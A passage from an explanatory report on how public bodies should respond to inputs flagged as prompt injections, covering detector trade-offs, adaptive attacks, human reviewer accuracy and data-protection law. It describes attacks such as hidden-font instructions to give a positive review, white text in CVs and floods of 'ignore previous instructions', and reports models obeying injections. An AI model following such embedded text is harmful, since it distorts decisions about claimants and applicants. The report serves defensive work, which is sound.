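| Qwen3-Next-80B | 32.7% | About 29 |

Against well-known attacks, refusing flagged inputs would add almost no protection for the two stronger models but a great deal for the third. An agency that runs a smaller model on its own servers, perhaps to keep personal data in-house, could give up much more protection by not refusing than one that uses a leading commercial model.

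These figures are not safe to rely on against a determined attacker. Man and colleagues also built a test in which the attacker sees how the system responds and adapts, with five attempts at each scenario. Without a guard, the attacks succeeded in 66.3% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 73.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 95.0% against Qwen3-Next-80B. The test is harsher than an agency's inbox, because the attacker could also rewrite the user's messages and had far more chance to adapt than a person who files one form and waits for a letter.

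*BASIS* (2026) describes a defence that rejects an input only if one classifier detects an injection and a second predicts that the model will follow it. In a test with a small model, Qwen3-8B, defences that relied on detection alone rejected nearly all the injections that the model would have resisted anyway. On the weaker attack templates, BASIS rejected 6.2% to 12.4% of such injections, and at most 3.8% of attacks succeeded.

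An agency might want to let through an injection that the model resisted, because the sender may not have written it. For example, a person reporting a scam might attach the scammer's message. However, BASIS needs access to the model's internal attention, so an agency that rents a hosted model probably couldn't use it. The test also used a simple task, judging whether a text is positive or negative.

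When a system withstands an attack, either the detector or the model may have stopped it. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) argues that a guard's share of the reported benefits and drawbacks can vary. An agency could estimate how much protection its own detector adds by running the same attacks with the detector on and then off. If nearly all of them fail both times, refusal adds little protection against that kind of attack.

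### Limiting what a flagged input can do

Flagging an input and continuing is less risky if something other than the model checks the result. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of nine defence configurations against more than 20,000 attacks by an automated attacker trying to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail used ordinary application code to check the model's answers before the user saw them, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

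Ordinary code can check a chatbot's output for a secret because the operator knows what the secret is. An agency could use such a check to stop the chatbot from disclosing case numbers or its own instructions, but not to establish that an assessment is fair, since code can't easily detect that a summary has left out half of a claimant's income.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack as needing a source, through which the attacker influences the system, and a sink, an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Rejecting a flagged input blocks the source, while restricting what the model can do blocks the sink. For example, if ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, OpenAI's system either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. David C also recommends that designers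 focus on fixed rules that constrain the system's actions, rather than only trying to keep malicious text from the model.

An agency could apply this to the claimant's form. The model would summarise the form despite the flag, but couldn't change bank details or close the earlier application without a caseworker's confirmation. Compared with refusal, this gives up much less protection than unrestricted processing would.

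A confirmation step works less well when the model's output is itself a judgment, such as a CV score for a recruiter. It then helps only if someone reads the CV instead of just approving the score.

### CivicShield's rules for passing, flagging and blocking

Patil's CivicShield is a design for a government chatbot with seven layers of defence, and it includes explicit rules for when to refuse. Patil simulated four of the layers:

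- A pattern filter looks for 20 known kinds of attack phrase.
- A semantic filter compares the meaning of each message with 15 hostile reference sentences and 15 about government services.
- A risk score rises or falls over the course of a conversation.
- An anomaly detector compares the whole conversation with innocent ones.

The semantic filter converts a message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. One test flags the message if its similarity to the average hostile sentence is more than 0.20 higher than its similarity to the average government sentence. It then drops the flag if the message is closer to legitimate discussion of security, such as a report of identity theft, than to the hostile sentences. That correction helped reduce the filter's false positive rate from 18.2% in an earlier version to 11.5%.

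The rules then decide what to do with a detection.

| Outcome | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | No layer detects anything | The model answers normally |
| Flag | Only the semantic filter detects something, with no support from another signal | The model processes the message, the system logs it and asks other models to check it, and a person reviews it later |
| Block | The pattern filter also detects something, the semantic filter fires on two or more turns, or the risk score exceeds 0.5 | The system refuses and offers an alternative, such as a transfer to a member of staff |

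A single suspicious signal is weak evidence, so CivicShield refuses an input only if there is a second one. If only the semantic filter flagged the claimant's sentence about ignoring a previous application, the chatbot would still process it.

Patil ran 1,436 scenarios, 720 innocent and 716 adversarial. The next table shows the drop in wrongly refused innocent scenarios and the accompanying loss of security.

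| | Refuse everything detected | CivicShield's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent scenarios refused | 13.8% | 2.9% |
| Adversarial scenarios refused | 72.9% | 29.3% |
| Adversarial scenarios flagged but processed | 0% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial scenarios passed without a flag | 27.1% | 27.1% |

In a comparison with other products, Patil lists CivicShield with a detection rate of 72.9% and a false positive rate of 2.9%, but no single policy achieved both. The detection rate counts flagged attacks as successes, while the false positive rate doesn't count flagged innocent messages as errors. The consistent pairs for a buyer to compare are 72.9% with 13.8%, which count flags in both rates, or 29.3% with 2.9%, which count them in neither.

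For direct injections, the category closest to this report's subject, the rules blocked 60%, flagged 30% and passed 10%. Refusing the flagged inputs too would have blocked 90%. With only 40 of these scenarios, the true share blocked by the rules could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%.

### The same exchange in ordinary traffic

In the simulation, the rules let 312 more adversarial scenarios reach the model and prevented 78 benign ones from being refused. Half of the scenarios were adversarial, but real traffic is mostly benign, so the trade-off would probably be more favorable in practice.

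Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 single messages, 100 of them direct injections, and the simulated rates apply. Refusing everything detected would stop 90 injections and turn away about 13,700 innocent messages. CivicShield's rules would stop 60 injections and turn away few or no innocent messages. The other 30 detected injections would be flagged but still reach the model, as would the roughly 13,700 flagged innocent messages.

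A reviewer looking for those 30 injections would have to read more than 450 innocent messages for each one. That number should be lower in practice, because Patil chose many of the innocent messages for their resemblance to harmful ones. Still, Patil aimed to send fewer than 5% of legitimate queries to human review, and in the simulation the rules flagged 10.8% of the innocent scenarios for review, in addition to those they blocked.

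### Where the remaining 2.9% comes from

All 21 innocent scenarios that the rules blocked were conversations with several turns. The simulation included 150 innocent conversations of this kind, so their false positive rate was 14.0%, the same as if the system had refused everything detected. The rules reduced false positives only among single messages, where they blocked none of the 570 innocent ones, while refusing everything detected would have blocked 78.

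The 2.9% is therefore an average of 0% and 14%, weighted by the mix of scenarios Patil chose. If half of an agency's chatbot users had conversations of several turns, the same rates would produce an overall figure of 7%. The simulation's results for longer conversations contradict Patil's conclusion that legitimate citizen queries are "*never* blocked", which is based on two public collections of single messages.

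Long conversations are likely to be the important ones, since a person with an irregular income, two children and a disputed overpayment may need ten turns, while a question about office hours needs one. However, Patil put security-related messages into 40% of the innocent conversations, so ordinary ones might be wrongly flagged less often.

Most of these false positives came from the anomaly detector, which flagged 16 of the 150 conversations. It measures six features of a conversation, such as its length and how much its subject drifts, and flags the conversation if any one of them is more than two standard deviations above the average for innocent conversations. Patil calculated that average from the same 150 conversations. If the six features were independent and followed a bell curve, the rule would flag about 13% of innocent conversations by design:

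1 − 0.977⁶ ≈ 0.13

The figure 0.977 is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point two standard deviations above the average. An agency could reduce these false positives with a stricter cut-off, but the detector would then catch fewer attacks.

The written blocking rules do not include the anomaly detector, but the simulation appears to have used it to block conversations. No innocent conversation had a risk score above 0.28, and the pattern filter flagged none of them, so the written rules could have blocked at most the five that the semantic filter flagged. The simulation also blocked 16.8% of one large collection of harmful requests, exactly the share that the anomaly detector flagged. An agency that followed the written rules would probably refuse fewer than 2.9% of innocent users, but it would also refuse fewer than 29.3% of attackers.

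### What the simulation did not test

Most of the adversarial scenarios are not injections. At least 516 of the 716 come from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two public collections of harmful requests, such as a request to write a sexist email about a colleague. The sender asks openly for something the chatbot shouldn't provide, and a well-trained model will often decline. An injection targets the model's ability to tell whose instructions to follow, so the model is a less dependable safeguard against it. The overall figures of 29.3% and 43.6% are therefore a poor guide to how the rules would handle injections. The scenarios are also all chats, so the results don't cover attacks in uploaded documents.

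Patil argues that 72.9% is the relevant detection rate for government because a flag activates the deeper layers, in which several models compare their answers and a person reviews the conversation. The simulation included neither layer. In the calculations, Patil assumes, without measuring either rate, that reviewers wrongly refuse almost no legitimate queries and let through 5% of attacks. Human review of a flagged message also happens afterwards, so even a perfect reviewer might discover an attack but couldn't stop the model from reading it.

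Patil did try some of the missed attacks on a real model. Of the 194 adversarial scenarios that no layer detected, Patil sent 30 to TinyLlama, a very small model, which complied with 26. From this Patil estimates that 23.5% of all adversarial scenarios would succeed, and calls the figure a conservative upper bound:

194 × 0.867 / 716 = 23.5%

The 23.5% figure leaves out the 312 flagged scenarios, which also reach the model. If TinyLlama complied with those at the same rate, the figure would be 61%. That is a poor forecast because a leading model would refuse far more of the flagged requests, which may also be more blatant and so easier to refuse. But 23.5% is an upper bound only if the untested layers stop every flagged attack.

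### Attackers who adapt to the detector

Refusal also protects less than a detector's test scores suggest, because attackers who adapt to a defence defeat most published detectors. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

This weakness narrows the difference in protection between refusing and flagging, because an injection that evades the detector reaches the model under either policy. Refusal mainly adds protection against crude attacks, and Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are useful for blocking some of those. Many of the attacks that public bodies receive may well be crude, such as a phrase an applicant copied from a website. Strong models also tend to resist these attacks without help, but the results for Qwen3-Next-80B show that an agency can't assume this of every model.

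Buying a better detector may not add much protection. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a detector that scores ten percent higher on a fixed benchmark is typically no harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. The agency would have fewer crude attacks to deal with, but would need other protection against skilled attackers.

### Does an instant refusal tell an attacker what to change?

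If a chatbot rejects a message within a second, the sender also learns that this version failed and can try another. Repeated attempts can make an attack more likely to succeed. The most robust model that *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could send at most 150 queries, and 66% when the attacker could use the full budget.

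If the system flags an input but continues, a chatbot user doesn't learn that the detector fired but does see the model's answer, which may show whether the attack worked. Holding an input for review gives an attacker the least information and delays it. If each answer took a day, 150 attempts would take five months, and staff would see every flagged attempt. Someone who files a document may see no result until the decision arrives, whichever response the agency chooses.

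An explanation can help an attacker more than a bare refusal does. Man and colleagues tested this with a guard that checks each action an AI assistant proposes, such as a payment, and sends a message the attacker can read when it rejects one. With one fixed message for every rejection, 30.3% of attacks succeeded. When the guard wrote a specific explanation each time, following handwritten rules about what it could reveal, 39.3% succeeded. Honest users gained little from these explanations. The share of their tasks that the assistant completed while under attack rose from 58.6% to 60.1%.

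Better explanations prevented most of this loss. Man and colleagues had the guard revise its guidance over several rounds of training against an attacker that read every message. They then ran the guard on a stronger model and compared the learned messages with a single fixed message, using the same learned guidance for the guard's decisions in both cases.

| Message after a rejection | Attacks that succeeded | Honest tasks completed under attack |
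|---|---|---|
| The same fixed message each time | 22.6% | 60.1% |
| A learned message specific to the case | 22.1% | 86.1% |

The difference lies in the explanation's content. A message that states the guard's rule gives an attacker a condition to satisfy. The learned messages instead referred to the user's original request, which helped the assistant return to that task. The guard was also instructed not to reveal how it detects attacks or suggest a remedy that someone could satisfy just by making a claim.

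An agency could write its refusals on the same principle. The message could say that a security check stopped the form and give a number to call with a claim reference. That tells the claimant what to do and tells an attacker almost nothing beyond the refusal itself. The person who takes the call can check the claimant's identity, so a false claim isn't enough.

The findings only partly apply to screened inputs. Man and colleagues' guard had a trusted record of what the user had asked for, while a detector screening a claimant's message has only the message, which may be the attack. They also trained each version of the guard only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

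Vague error messages may hide less than operators hope. *0%, 45%, or 99%* cites a study by Hackett and Garraghan (2026) in which outsiders distinguished a detector's block from a model's own refusal with an F1 of 0.98. If attackers can tell that a filter stopped them, concealing it in the error message mainly confuses honest users. Patil acknowledges that the pattern of refusals alone could reveal which topics a system restricts.

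An agency can also limit the number of attempts. This is easier where senders identify themselves, as benefit claimants do, than in an anonymous chatbot. But a strict limit would lock out honest people trying to rephrase. The agency could send the case to a staff member after the third refusal instead of blocking the account.

The agency can learn from failed attempts too. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack before it works, and advises operators to log enough to notice the early stages. An agency that notices a series of similar flagged messages could restrict the model's permissions before one gets through. When flagged inputs are refused automatically, the agency gets that warning only if somebody reads the log.

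## Can human reviewers tell false alarms from attacks?

Holding a flagged input for review helps only if the reviewer judges it correctly. A reviewer can reject a legitimate input because the detector flagged it, or let an injection through to the model. Working conditions can make either mistake more likely.

### What the reviewer has to do

The reviewer needs to see the original page and the extracted text side by side, with the flagged passage marked in both. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) describes a font that shows a person ordinary words such as "copyright information" while software extracts an instruction to give the paper a positive review, so a reviewer who sees only the page could miss the attack. The reviewer also needs the page because the extracted text doesn't show whether the words were visible on it.

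Reviewers may spend longer finding the suspicious passage than judging it. If a detector returns a single score for a fifty-page appeal, the reviewer has to search the document for the cause, so the system should at least show which part triggered the flag.

The reviewer then decides whether the passage is an instruction to a model, which often takes no technical knowledge. For example, a caseworker can see at once that a claimant who writes "ignore my previous application" is addressing the agency rather than a model.

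It is harder to tell whether the sender acted deliberately, but the reviewer often doesn't need to. Intent matters if the agency wants to penalise someone. To decide the claim, an official can read the document without using the model, so an injection has no model to influence. This is slower, but it suits doubtful cases because nobody has to prove what the sender intended.

| Flagged passage | What would settle the matter | Difficulty |
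|---|---|---|
| A visible "ignore my previous application" | The sentence itself | Easy |
| Leftover text from a form template | The blank form | Easy, if the reviewer has it |
| A scammer's command quoted in a complaint | The rest of the letter | Usually easy |
| A contract clause addressed to AI reviewers | What the clause asks for, and whether the sender may ask for it | Hard |
| Job requirements copied into a CV in white text | Who added them, which the file may not show | Hard |
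| A hidden command labelled "security test" | Confirmation from outside the document | Hard |

Contracts are hard to screen because they are full of legitimate commands, and some now address AI systems openly. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, ran eleven detectors on 510 ordinary contracts from a public collection. Four flagged more than 40% of the contracts, and two flagged every one. When the researchers inserted a harmless instruction addressed to an AI system, Claude Haiku 4.5, a mid-sized language model, flagged it about 80% of the time, while the larger Claude Opus 4.8 avoided the mistake. A human reviewer who treats every sentence addressed to a machine as an attack would make the same mistake as Haiku.

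The white text in the CV contains no command, and neither does most of the hidden text that Zhang and colleagues found in résumés. A reviewer who is asked only whether the text is an instruction would have to say no, even though it could mislead the model. The agency therefore needs a separate rule for hidden evidence.

### How researchers judged 5,251 suspicious items

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) did much the same job as a reviewer, on a large scale. They searched GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs, for text that the site hides from readers but passes to AI agents. They used language models to screen and label the results, removed text that came from the projects' own templates, and reviewed the remaining 5,251 items individually under written rules.

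One rule defined an attack as text that tries to make another party's agent act against that party. Under another rule, reviewers excluded a declared security test if it could do no harm, but they counted a command as an attack if it merely claimed to be a test, because any attacker can make that claim. An agency could apply the same reasoning to a hidden note saying that its IT department has approved the file.

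The language model labelled 1,019 of the items as attacks, and the reviewers confirmed 32 of them. An organisation that penalised the senders because of the label would have been wrong 97% of the time. The reviewers also found 11 attacks among items that the model had given a milder label.

The model saw little beyond a title and the hidden text, while the reviewers could open the whole item, the project and, where relevant, its code. A caseworker who sees only an excerpt and a warning would have as little to go on as the model did. Even with the extra context, Nakibly and Babo dropped 502 hidden markers from their count because they couldn't find anything that read them. An agency can't leave such items out as researchers can, because it still has to decide the claim.

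The study doesn't measure how often careful reviewers are wrong, because it counts the reviewers' own judgments as correct. A second reader labelled 243 of the items without seeing the first labels, and the readers then settled their disagreements by discussion. That makes the labels more consistent, but it can't reveal a mistake that both readers made.

Agreement between reviewers is still worth measuring, provided the measure allows for chance. Cohen's kappa does this, with pₒ for the share of cases on which two people agree and pₑ for the share on which they would agree by chance:

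κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

If two reviewers each call 90% of flagged inputs innocent, they would agree on 82% by chance. Actual agreement of 90% would therefore give a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only 0.44. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, three people reached a kappa of 0.85 when they judged whether an agent had obeyed an injection. They had a detailed codebook and could see the injected instruction in each item, whereas a benefits reviewer has to work out whether there is an injection at all.

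### The experiment that seems to be missing

No controlled experiment seems to have measured how accurately people sort flagged inputs into attacks and false alarms. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) states that a human in the loop "would likely catch injections". That is plausible for the attack it used, a sentence added to the end of each essay, because a teacher reading the essay would see it. It is much less plausible for injected text that isn't visible on the page.

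*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test, a study of 303 people using compromised AI agents. Each person did three of nine tasks. In one of the nine, the participant acted as a recruiter and asked an agent to pick the best candidate, while a hidden prompt in a CV distorted the ranking. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

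| Warning | Share who noticed anything unusual |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task | 25.0% |

Only 2.7% of participants could correctly describe the attack, and even with an interrupting alert, three quarters were unaware of a problem. The participants were trying to finish a task rather than review a suspicious file, so these figures are weak evidence of how a dedicated reviewer would do. They are more relevant to a caseworker under flag and continue, whose main task is the claim.

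The interrupting alert helped most when people could check the output easily. In the cover-letter task, 40% of participants noticed something with the alert, compared with 6.3% with the opening notice. In the travel-booking task, the figures were 15% and 7.9%. A warning that quotes the suspicious sentence should therefore help a caseworker more than an instruction to compare the summary with a forty-page original. Some participants who missed the attack said the alerts made them trust the system more. The comparisons between warnings are somewhat uncertain because the paper lists group sizes of about 100 each in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another.

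### Agreeing with the machine too readily

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In a review queue, it would lead an official to confirm a false alarm because they assume the input was flagged for a good reason. It can also lead a caseworker to assume that inputs the detector did not flag are safe and stop checking them.

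In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public followed incorrect advice from an algorithm in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at West Point, the army's officer academy, did so in 3.9%. If officials confirmed false flags at those rates, the agency in the earlier example would refuse about 178 of its 1,980 innocent flagged submissions at the public's rate, or 77 at the cadets' rate. Either would be far better than refusing all 1,980, but nobody knows whether these rates would apply to benefits officers reading letters.

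Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. In a review queue, that would mean releasing real injections. Training an official to distrust the detector could therefore lead them to reject fewer harmless inputs but release more attacks.

Michigan's unemployment agency later reversed 44% of the fraud findings that had involved an investigator as well as a computer. The investigators may have lacked time or information rather than deferred to the computer, but their involvement didn't make the findings reliable.

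The size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites studies in which complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, while having to answer to others reduces it. Reducing the operator's mental load can also help, according to research cited in *Computer Says No* (2021). These findings support showing an agency's reviewers the exact passage, giving them enough time and asking them for a written reason. Nakibly and Babo recorded a one-line note for every finding, and an agency could do the same.

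### Growing tired of warnings

After clearing many false alarms, a reviewer may start to clear flagged inputs without reading them, which security teams call alert fatigue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) identifies the rarity of real attacks as a main cause. If one submission in a thousand is an injection, the detector in the earlier example flags about 22 harmless inputs for every real attack.

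Coding assistants ask the user for permission before running certain commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic previously reported 93%. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, a research company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

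Anthropic published these results in support of making the automatic check the default. The testers also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects. The drop over time may partly reflect differences between people, since testers who reached 50 requests quickly may have been less careful from the start. Still, the results give good reason to doubt that human reviewers will catch nearly everything. Patil assumes in the CivicShield calculations that reviewers let through 5% of attacks, but these testers let through 86%.

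People reviewing flagged inputs should do better than programmers answering a stream of permission requests, because their job is to examine the input, whereas the programmer wants to get back to work. Claude Code users also rejected 39% of the plans the assistant presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so the same people can be critical when they have a proposal to assess.

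Poorly explained requests make review harder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command without making its effect clear. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviewing information because of time pressure, fatigue or overload. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. The same can be true of a flagged sentence. For example, a reviewer can't interpret "Use the second version" without seeing that the claimant sent two versions.

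### When the flag reaches the person who decides the merits

A flag can harm an applicant even after the agency has let the document through. An official who has read "possible manipulation detected" may judge the rest of the application more harshly without noticing.

In Bicakci's design for grant evaluation, the panel that makes the funding decision also receives the report of suspicious features. Bicakci describes detection of an injection attempt as a "scored meta-attribute" of the evaluation. If an applicant's file contains a leftover instruction from a template, the panel could therefore see a security finding beside the scores for scientific quality.

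The agency has good reason to keep the report, because an auditor or appeal body needs to know what the software removed, and a panel should know if an injection may have distorted a score. But the agency can keep the report without showing it to the panel. A separate reviewer could examine the flag first and, if it is false, send the proposal to the panel without mentioning the flag. If the reviewer finds a real injection, the agency can have people score the proposal without the model and deal with any misconduct separately.

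Separating the roles works because a panel can't hold a flag against an applicant if it doesn't know about the flag. This needs at least two people, which a small office may not have. A single caseworker there could record a provisional view of the claim before opening the warning, provided they work from the document and not the model's summary. The agency should also set a date for removing cleared flags from the case file, so that false alarms don't influence later decisions.

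A blind second reading, in which the second reader sees the document but not the detector's score or the first reader's conclusion, can keep one reviewer's suspicion from influencing the next. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) used this method to recheck 84 cases in which a person and an automated evaluator had disagreed about whether an attack on a model had succeeded. The second readers reversed the original human label in 18 cases (21%).

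These were disputed cases, so the rate for ordinary ones should be lower. The readers were also judging a model's answers to harmful requests, not suspected injections. Still, the result shows that a single human reading can be unreliable when a case is disputed. Giving every flagged input a second reading would double the work, so an agency could limit second readings to proposed refusals, where a mistake does the most harm to the sender, and a random sample of releases, to look for missed attacks.

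### When suspicious inputs fill the queue

An attacker can waste reviewers' time with little effort. In the earlier example, one batch of flagged submissions needed 480 hours of review. If someone sent 2,000 more messages containing "ignore previous instructions", reviewing them at ten minutes each would take another 333 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work. The attacker might not care whether any of these messages reaches the model. The aim could be to delay other people's claims, or tired reviewers might let a more careful attack through.

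A queue can also fail without an attacker. The survey of security alerts defines an uninvestigated rate:

uninvestigated rate = alerts without a decision / all alerts

A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each input can handle 240 in a 40-hour week. If 288 arrive each week, 48 of them (17%) remain undecided. After ten weeks, the backlog is 480 inputs, and a new arrival would wait two weeks for a decision. An agency that reports only its accuracy would leave out this delay.

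The best way to protect the review queue is to keep obvious false alarms out of it. Nakibly and Babo compared each hidden passage with the templates that the projects supplied, which removed 7,890 of 13,141 items (60%) before human review. An agency could do the same with its own forms.

However, their matching rule would be too generous as a security check. It accepts two passages as the same if they share at least 85% of their distinct words:

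shared words / all words in either passage ≥ 0.85

An attacker could take a template passage with 100 different words, add "give this application the maximum score", and still pass. The agency should remove its own text and run the detector on the rest.

A stronger language model could also sort the flagged inputs. Heimann and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 screen contracts and sent only its positive findings to Claude Opus 4.8. The combination raised no false alarms on ordinary contracts and caught 90% of the planted review instructions, for less than a sixth of the cost of using the larger model on every contract. The researchers planted fixed attacks, so a determined attacker might evade detection more often. An agency could limit that risk by using the second model only to decide which inputs people read first, not to release or refuse any.

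Sampling is useful for a large batch of similar messages, but it can't establish that every sender is hostile. If staff read a random 60 of 2,000 near-identical messages and find no innocent ones, up to about 5% of the senders, or 100 people, could still be innocent. The sample would justify putting the batch at the end of the queue, behind claims with deadlines, but not deleting it.

A time limit on review keeps people from waiting indefinitely, but what happens when it expires matters as much as its length. Refusing the document automatically would punish honest senders for the agency's backlog, while releasing it to the model would let attackers get through easily by flooding the queue and waiting. It is safer to send the document to an official who reads it without the model. This still takes staff time, so the agency needs people it can reassign when the queue grows.

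### Does human review only make a poor detector look acceptable?

An agency can more easily buy and keep a bad detector if it promises the public that a person checks every refusal. If the reviewer usually agrees with the software, or has three minutes for a task that takes ten, the check changes few outcomes. But it still makes the system look safe, and when a refusal turns out to be wrong, the agency can blame the reviewer instead of the detector or the managers who chose it.

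Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews research in which people struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm's predictions are and typically depart from its advice in the wrong cases. US judges often override algorithmic advice, typically for the worse. Human discretion can also introduce new inconsistency and bias, so replacing automatic rejection with human review doesn't necessarily make outcomes fairer.

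This criticism is weaker for injection flags than for predictions. A judge who sees a risk score can't look up whether the defendant will commit another crime, but a caseworker can read the flagged sentence, compare it with the blank form and check whether the claimant has an earlier application. The many false labels that Nakibly and Babo corrected suggest that people can do this well when they have the full context. The criticism is stronger for hidden text whose origin nobody can establish. In those cases, the caseworker should process the document without the model rather than guess at intent.

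Reviewers also need the authority to act on what they find. If releasing a document requires a supervisor's signature but refusing it doesn't, a busy reviewer has a reason to refuse. The agency should let the reviewer release the document, ask the sender a question or pass it to a colleague without treating any of these as an exception. It should also base staffing on how long reviews take, rather than shorten reviews to fit the staff it has.

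The agency can measure reviewers' accuracy by putting known cases among the ordinary ones and seeing what reviewers do, a method suggested by Anthropic's experiment. It could plant both injections and innocent letters that look suspicious, in test files that have no effect if a reviewer releases them. It needs a fair number of each for a precise estimate. If reviewers released 10 of 100 planted injections, the true release rate could still be anywhere from about 6% to 17%.

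The results have to affect the detector as well as the staff. Barach advises sending flags to people with the evidence attached instead of rejecting the document, and recommends tracking whether flagged documents changed decisions. If reviewers clear 95 of every 100 inputs that a rule flags, the agency should change or remove the rule. Otherwise reviewers will keep correcting the same mistake, and each person it affects will still have to wait.

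## What must a public body do before it refuses or penalises a flagged submission?

A public body can respond to a suspected injection by screening the submission, refusing to consider it or penalising the sender. Screening only keeps suspicious text away from the model. The law requires a fairer procedure for refusals and penalties, because a refusal can deprive the sender of a benefit or an appeal, and a penalty implies misconduct. This applies even if the body calls a refusal a security measure, because the legal tests depend mainly on the effect on the person.

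### When a refusal counts as a decision about a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. A detector that refuses a benefit claim without an official's involvement processes the claimant's personal data automatically. The agency then has to ask whether the refusal is a "decision" and whether its effect is serious enough.

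The EU's Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay debts. A lender had turned someone down after receiving SCHUFA's information. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people would lose protection, because a lender usually can't explain a score that another company calculated.

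An agency that automatically refuses every input above a threshold can't argue, as SCHUFA did, that someone else makes the decision. The SCHUFA ruling matters more when an official confirms each refusal. If the official nearly always follows the detector, as people sometimes do with automated advice, a court could treat the flag as the real decision. But SCHUFA's score predicted a person's behaviour, while a detector's score describes a text, and no court seems to have applied the ruling to an injection detector.

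The seriousness of the effect depends on what the person sent. Blocking a question about opening hours wouldn't meet the test, but refusing an appeal probably would if the deadline then passed. The claimant's corrected form is less obvious, because refusing the form doesn't formally refuse the benefit. But if the agency then decides the claim on the old form, the refusal has affected the payment.

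Article 22 allows fully automated decisions in three situations: where a contract requires them, where a law authorises them and protects the person's interests, or where the person explicitly consents. A benefits office would normally need such a law. Consent is a poor basis because a claimant who needs the money can hardly refuse. The rules are stricter for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health information, which benefit claims often contain.

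If a flagged form is held for a caseworker who really considers it, the decision is no longer solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. Article 22 protects only individuals, so a company whose grant application is automatically refused would have to rely on other law.

A person subject to an automated decision can also ask how it was made. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. If the company claims the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. By analogy, an agency that refuses to reveal which words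 triggered a flag, since that could help attackers, might have to justify the secrecy to a regulator or judge.

### The UK's newer rules

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's inherited Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Article 22 prohibited significant automated decisions unless an exception applied, whereas the new articles generally permit them if the organisation provides safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

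A UK agency may let a detector refuse some forms by itself, but it must tell the claimant that there is a decision they can contest, which a generic error message doesn't do.

The stricter rule still applies to sensitive data such as health information. A significant decision based even partly on such data can't be solely automated unless the person explicitly consents, or the decision meets legal conditions that include a substantial public interest. If an agency automatically refuses a doctor's letter because a detector flagged it, the agency could argue that it based the refusal on a suspicious phrase and not on the diagnosis. That argument is untested, and the detector did process the whole letter. Until a court settles the point, it would be safer to have a person look at every flagged medical document.

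Older principles of public law also require notice of a refusal. In *Anufrijeva* (2003), the Home Office recorded internally that it had refused a woman's asylum claim, and her income support stopped months before anyone told her of the decision. The House of Lords held that the refusal had no legal effect until the government told her. By the same reasoning, an agency would struggle to rely on a refusal recorded only in a security log.

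Public bodies in Great Britain must also consider how their practices affect people of different races and sexes, and people with disabilities. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty because the force had never properly checked whether its facial recognition software was biased. The supplier had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court held that this didn't excuse the police. An agency that buys a detector should expect a similar ruling if it hasn't tested the software on letters from second-language writers or users of assistive technology.

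### What the EU AI Act will add

The EU AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. In the public sector, these include systems that assess eligibility for essential benefits, help examine asylum and visa applications, or assist judges in researching and applying the law. Systems that screen job applicants or decide on admission to education also count as high-risk. Systems used for research grants or public consultations do not, and neither do chatbots that only give out general information.

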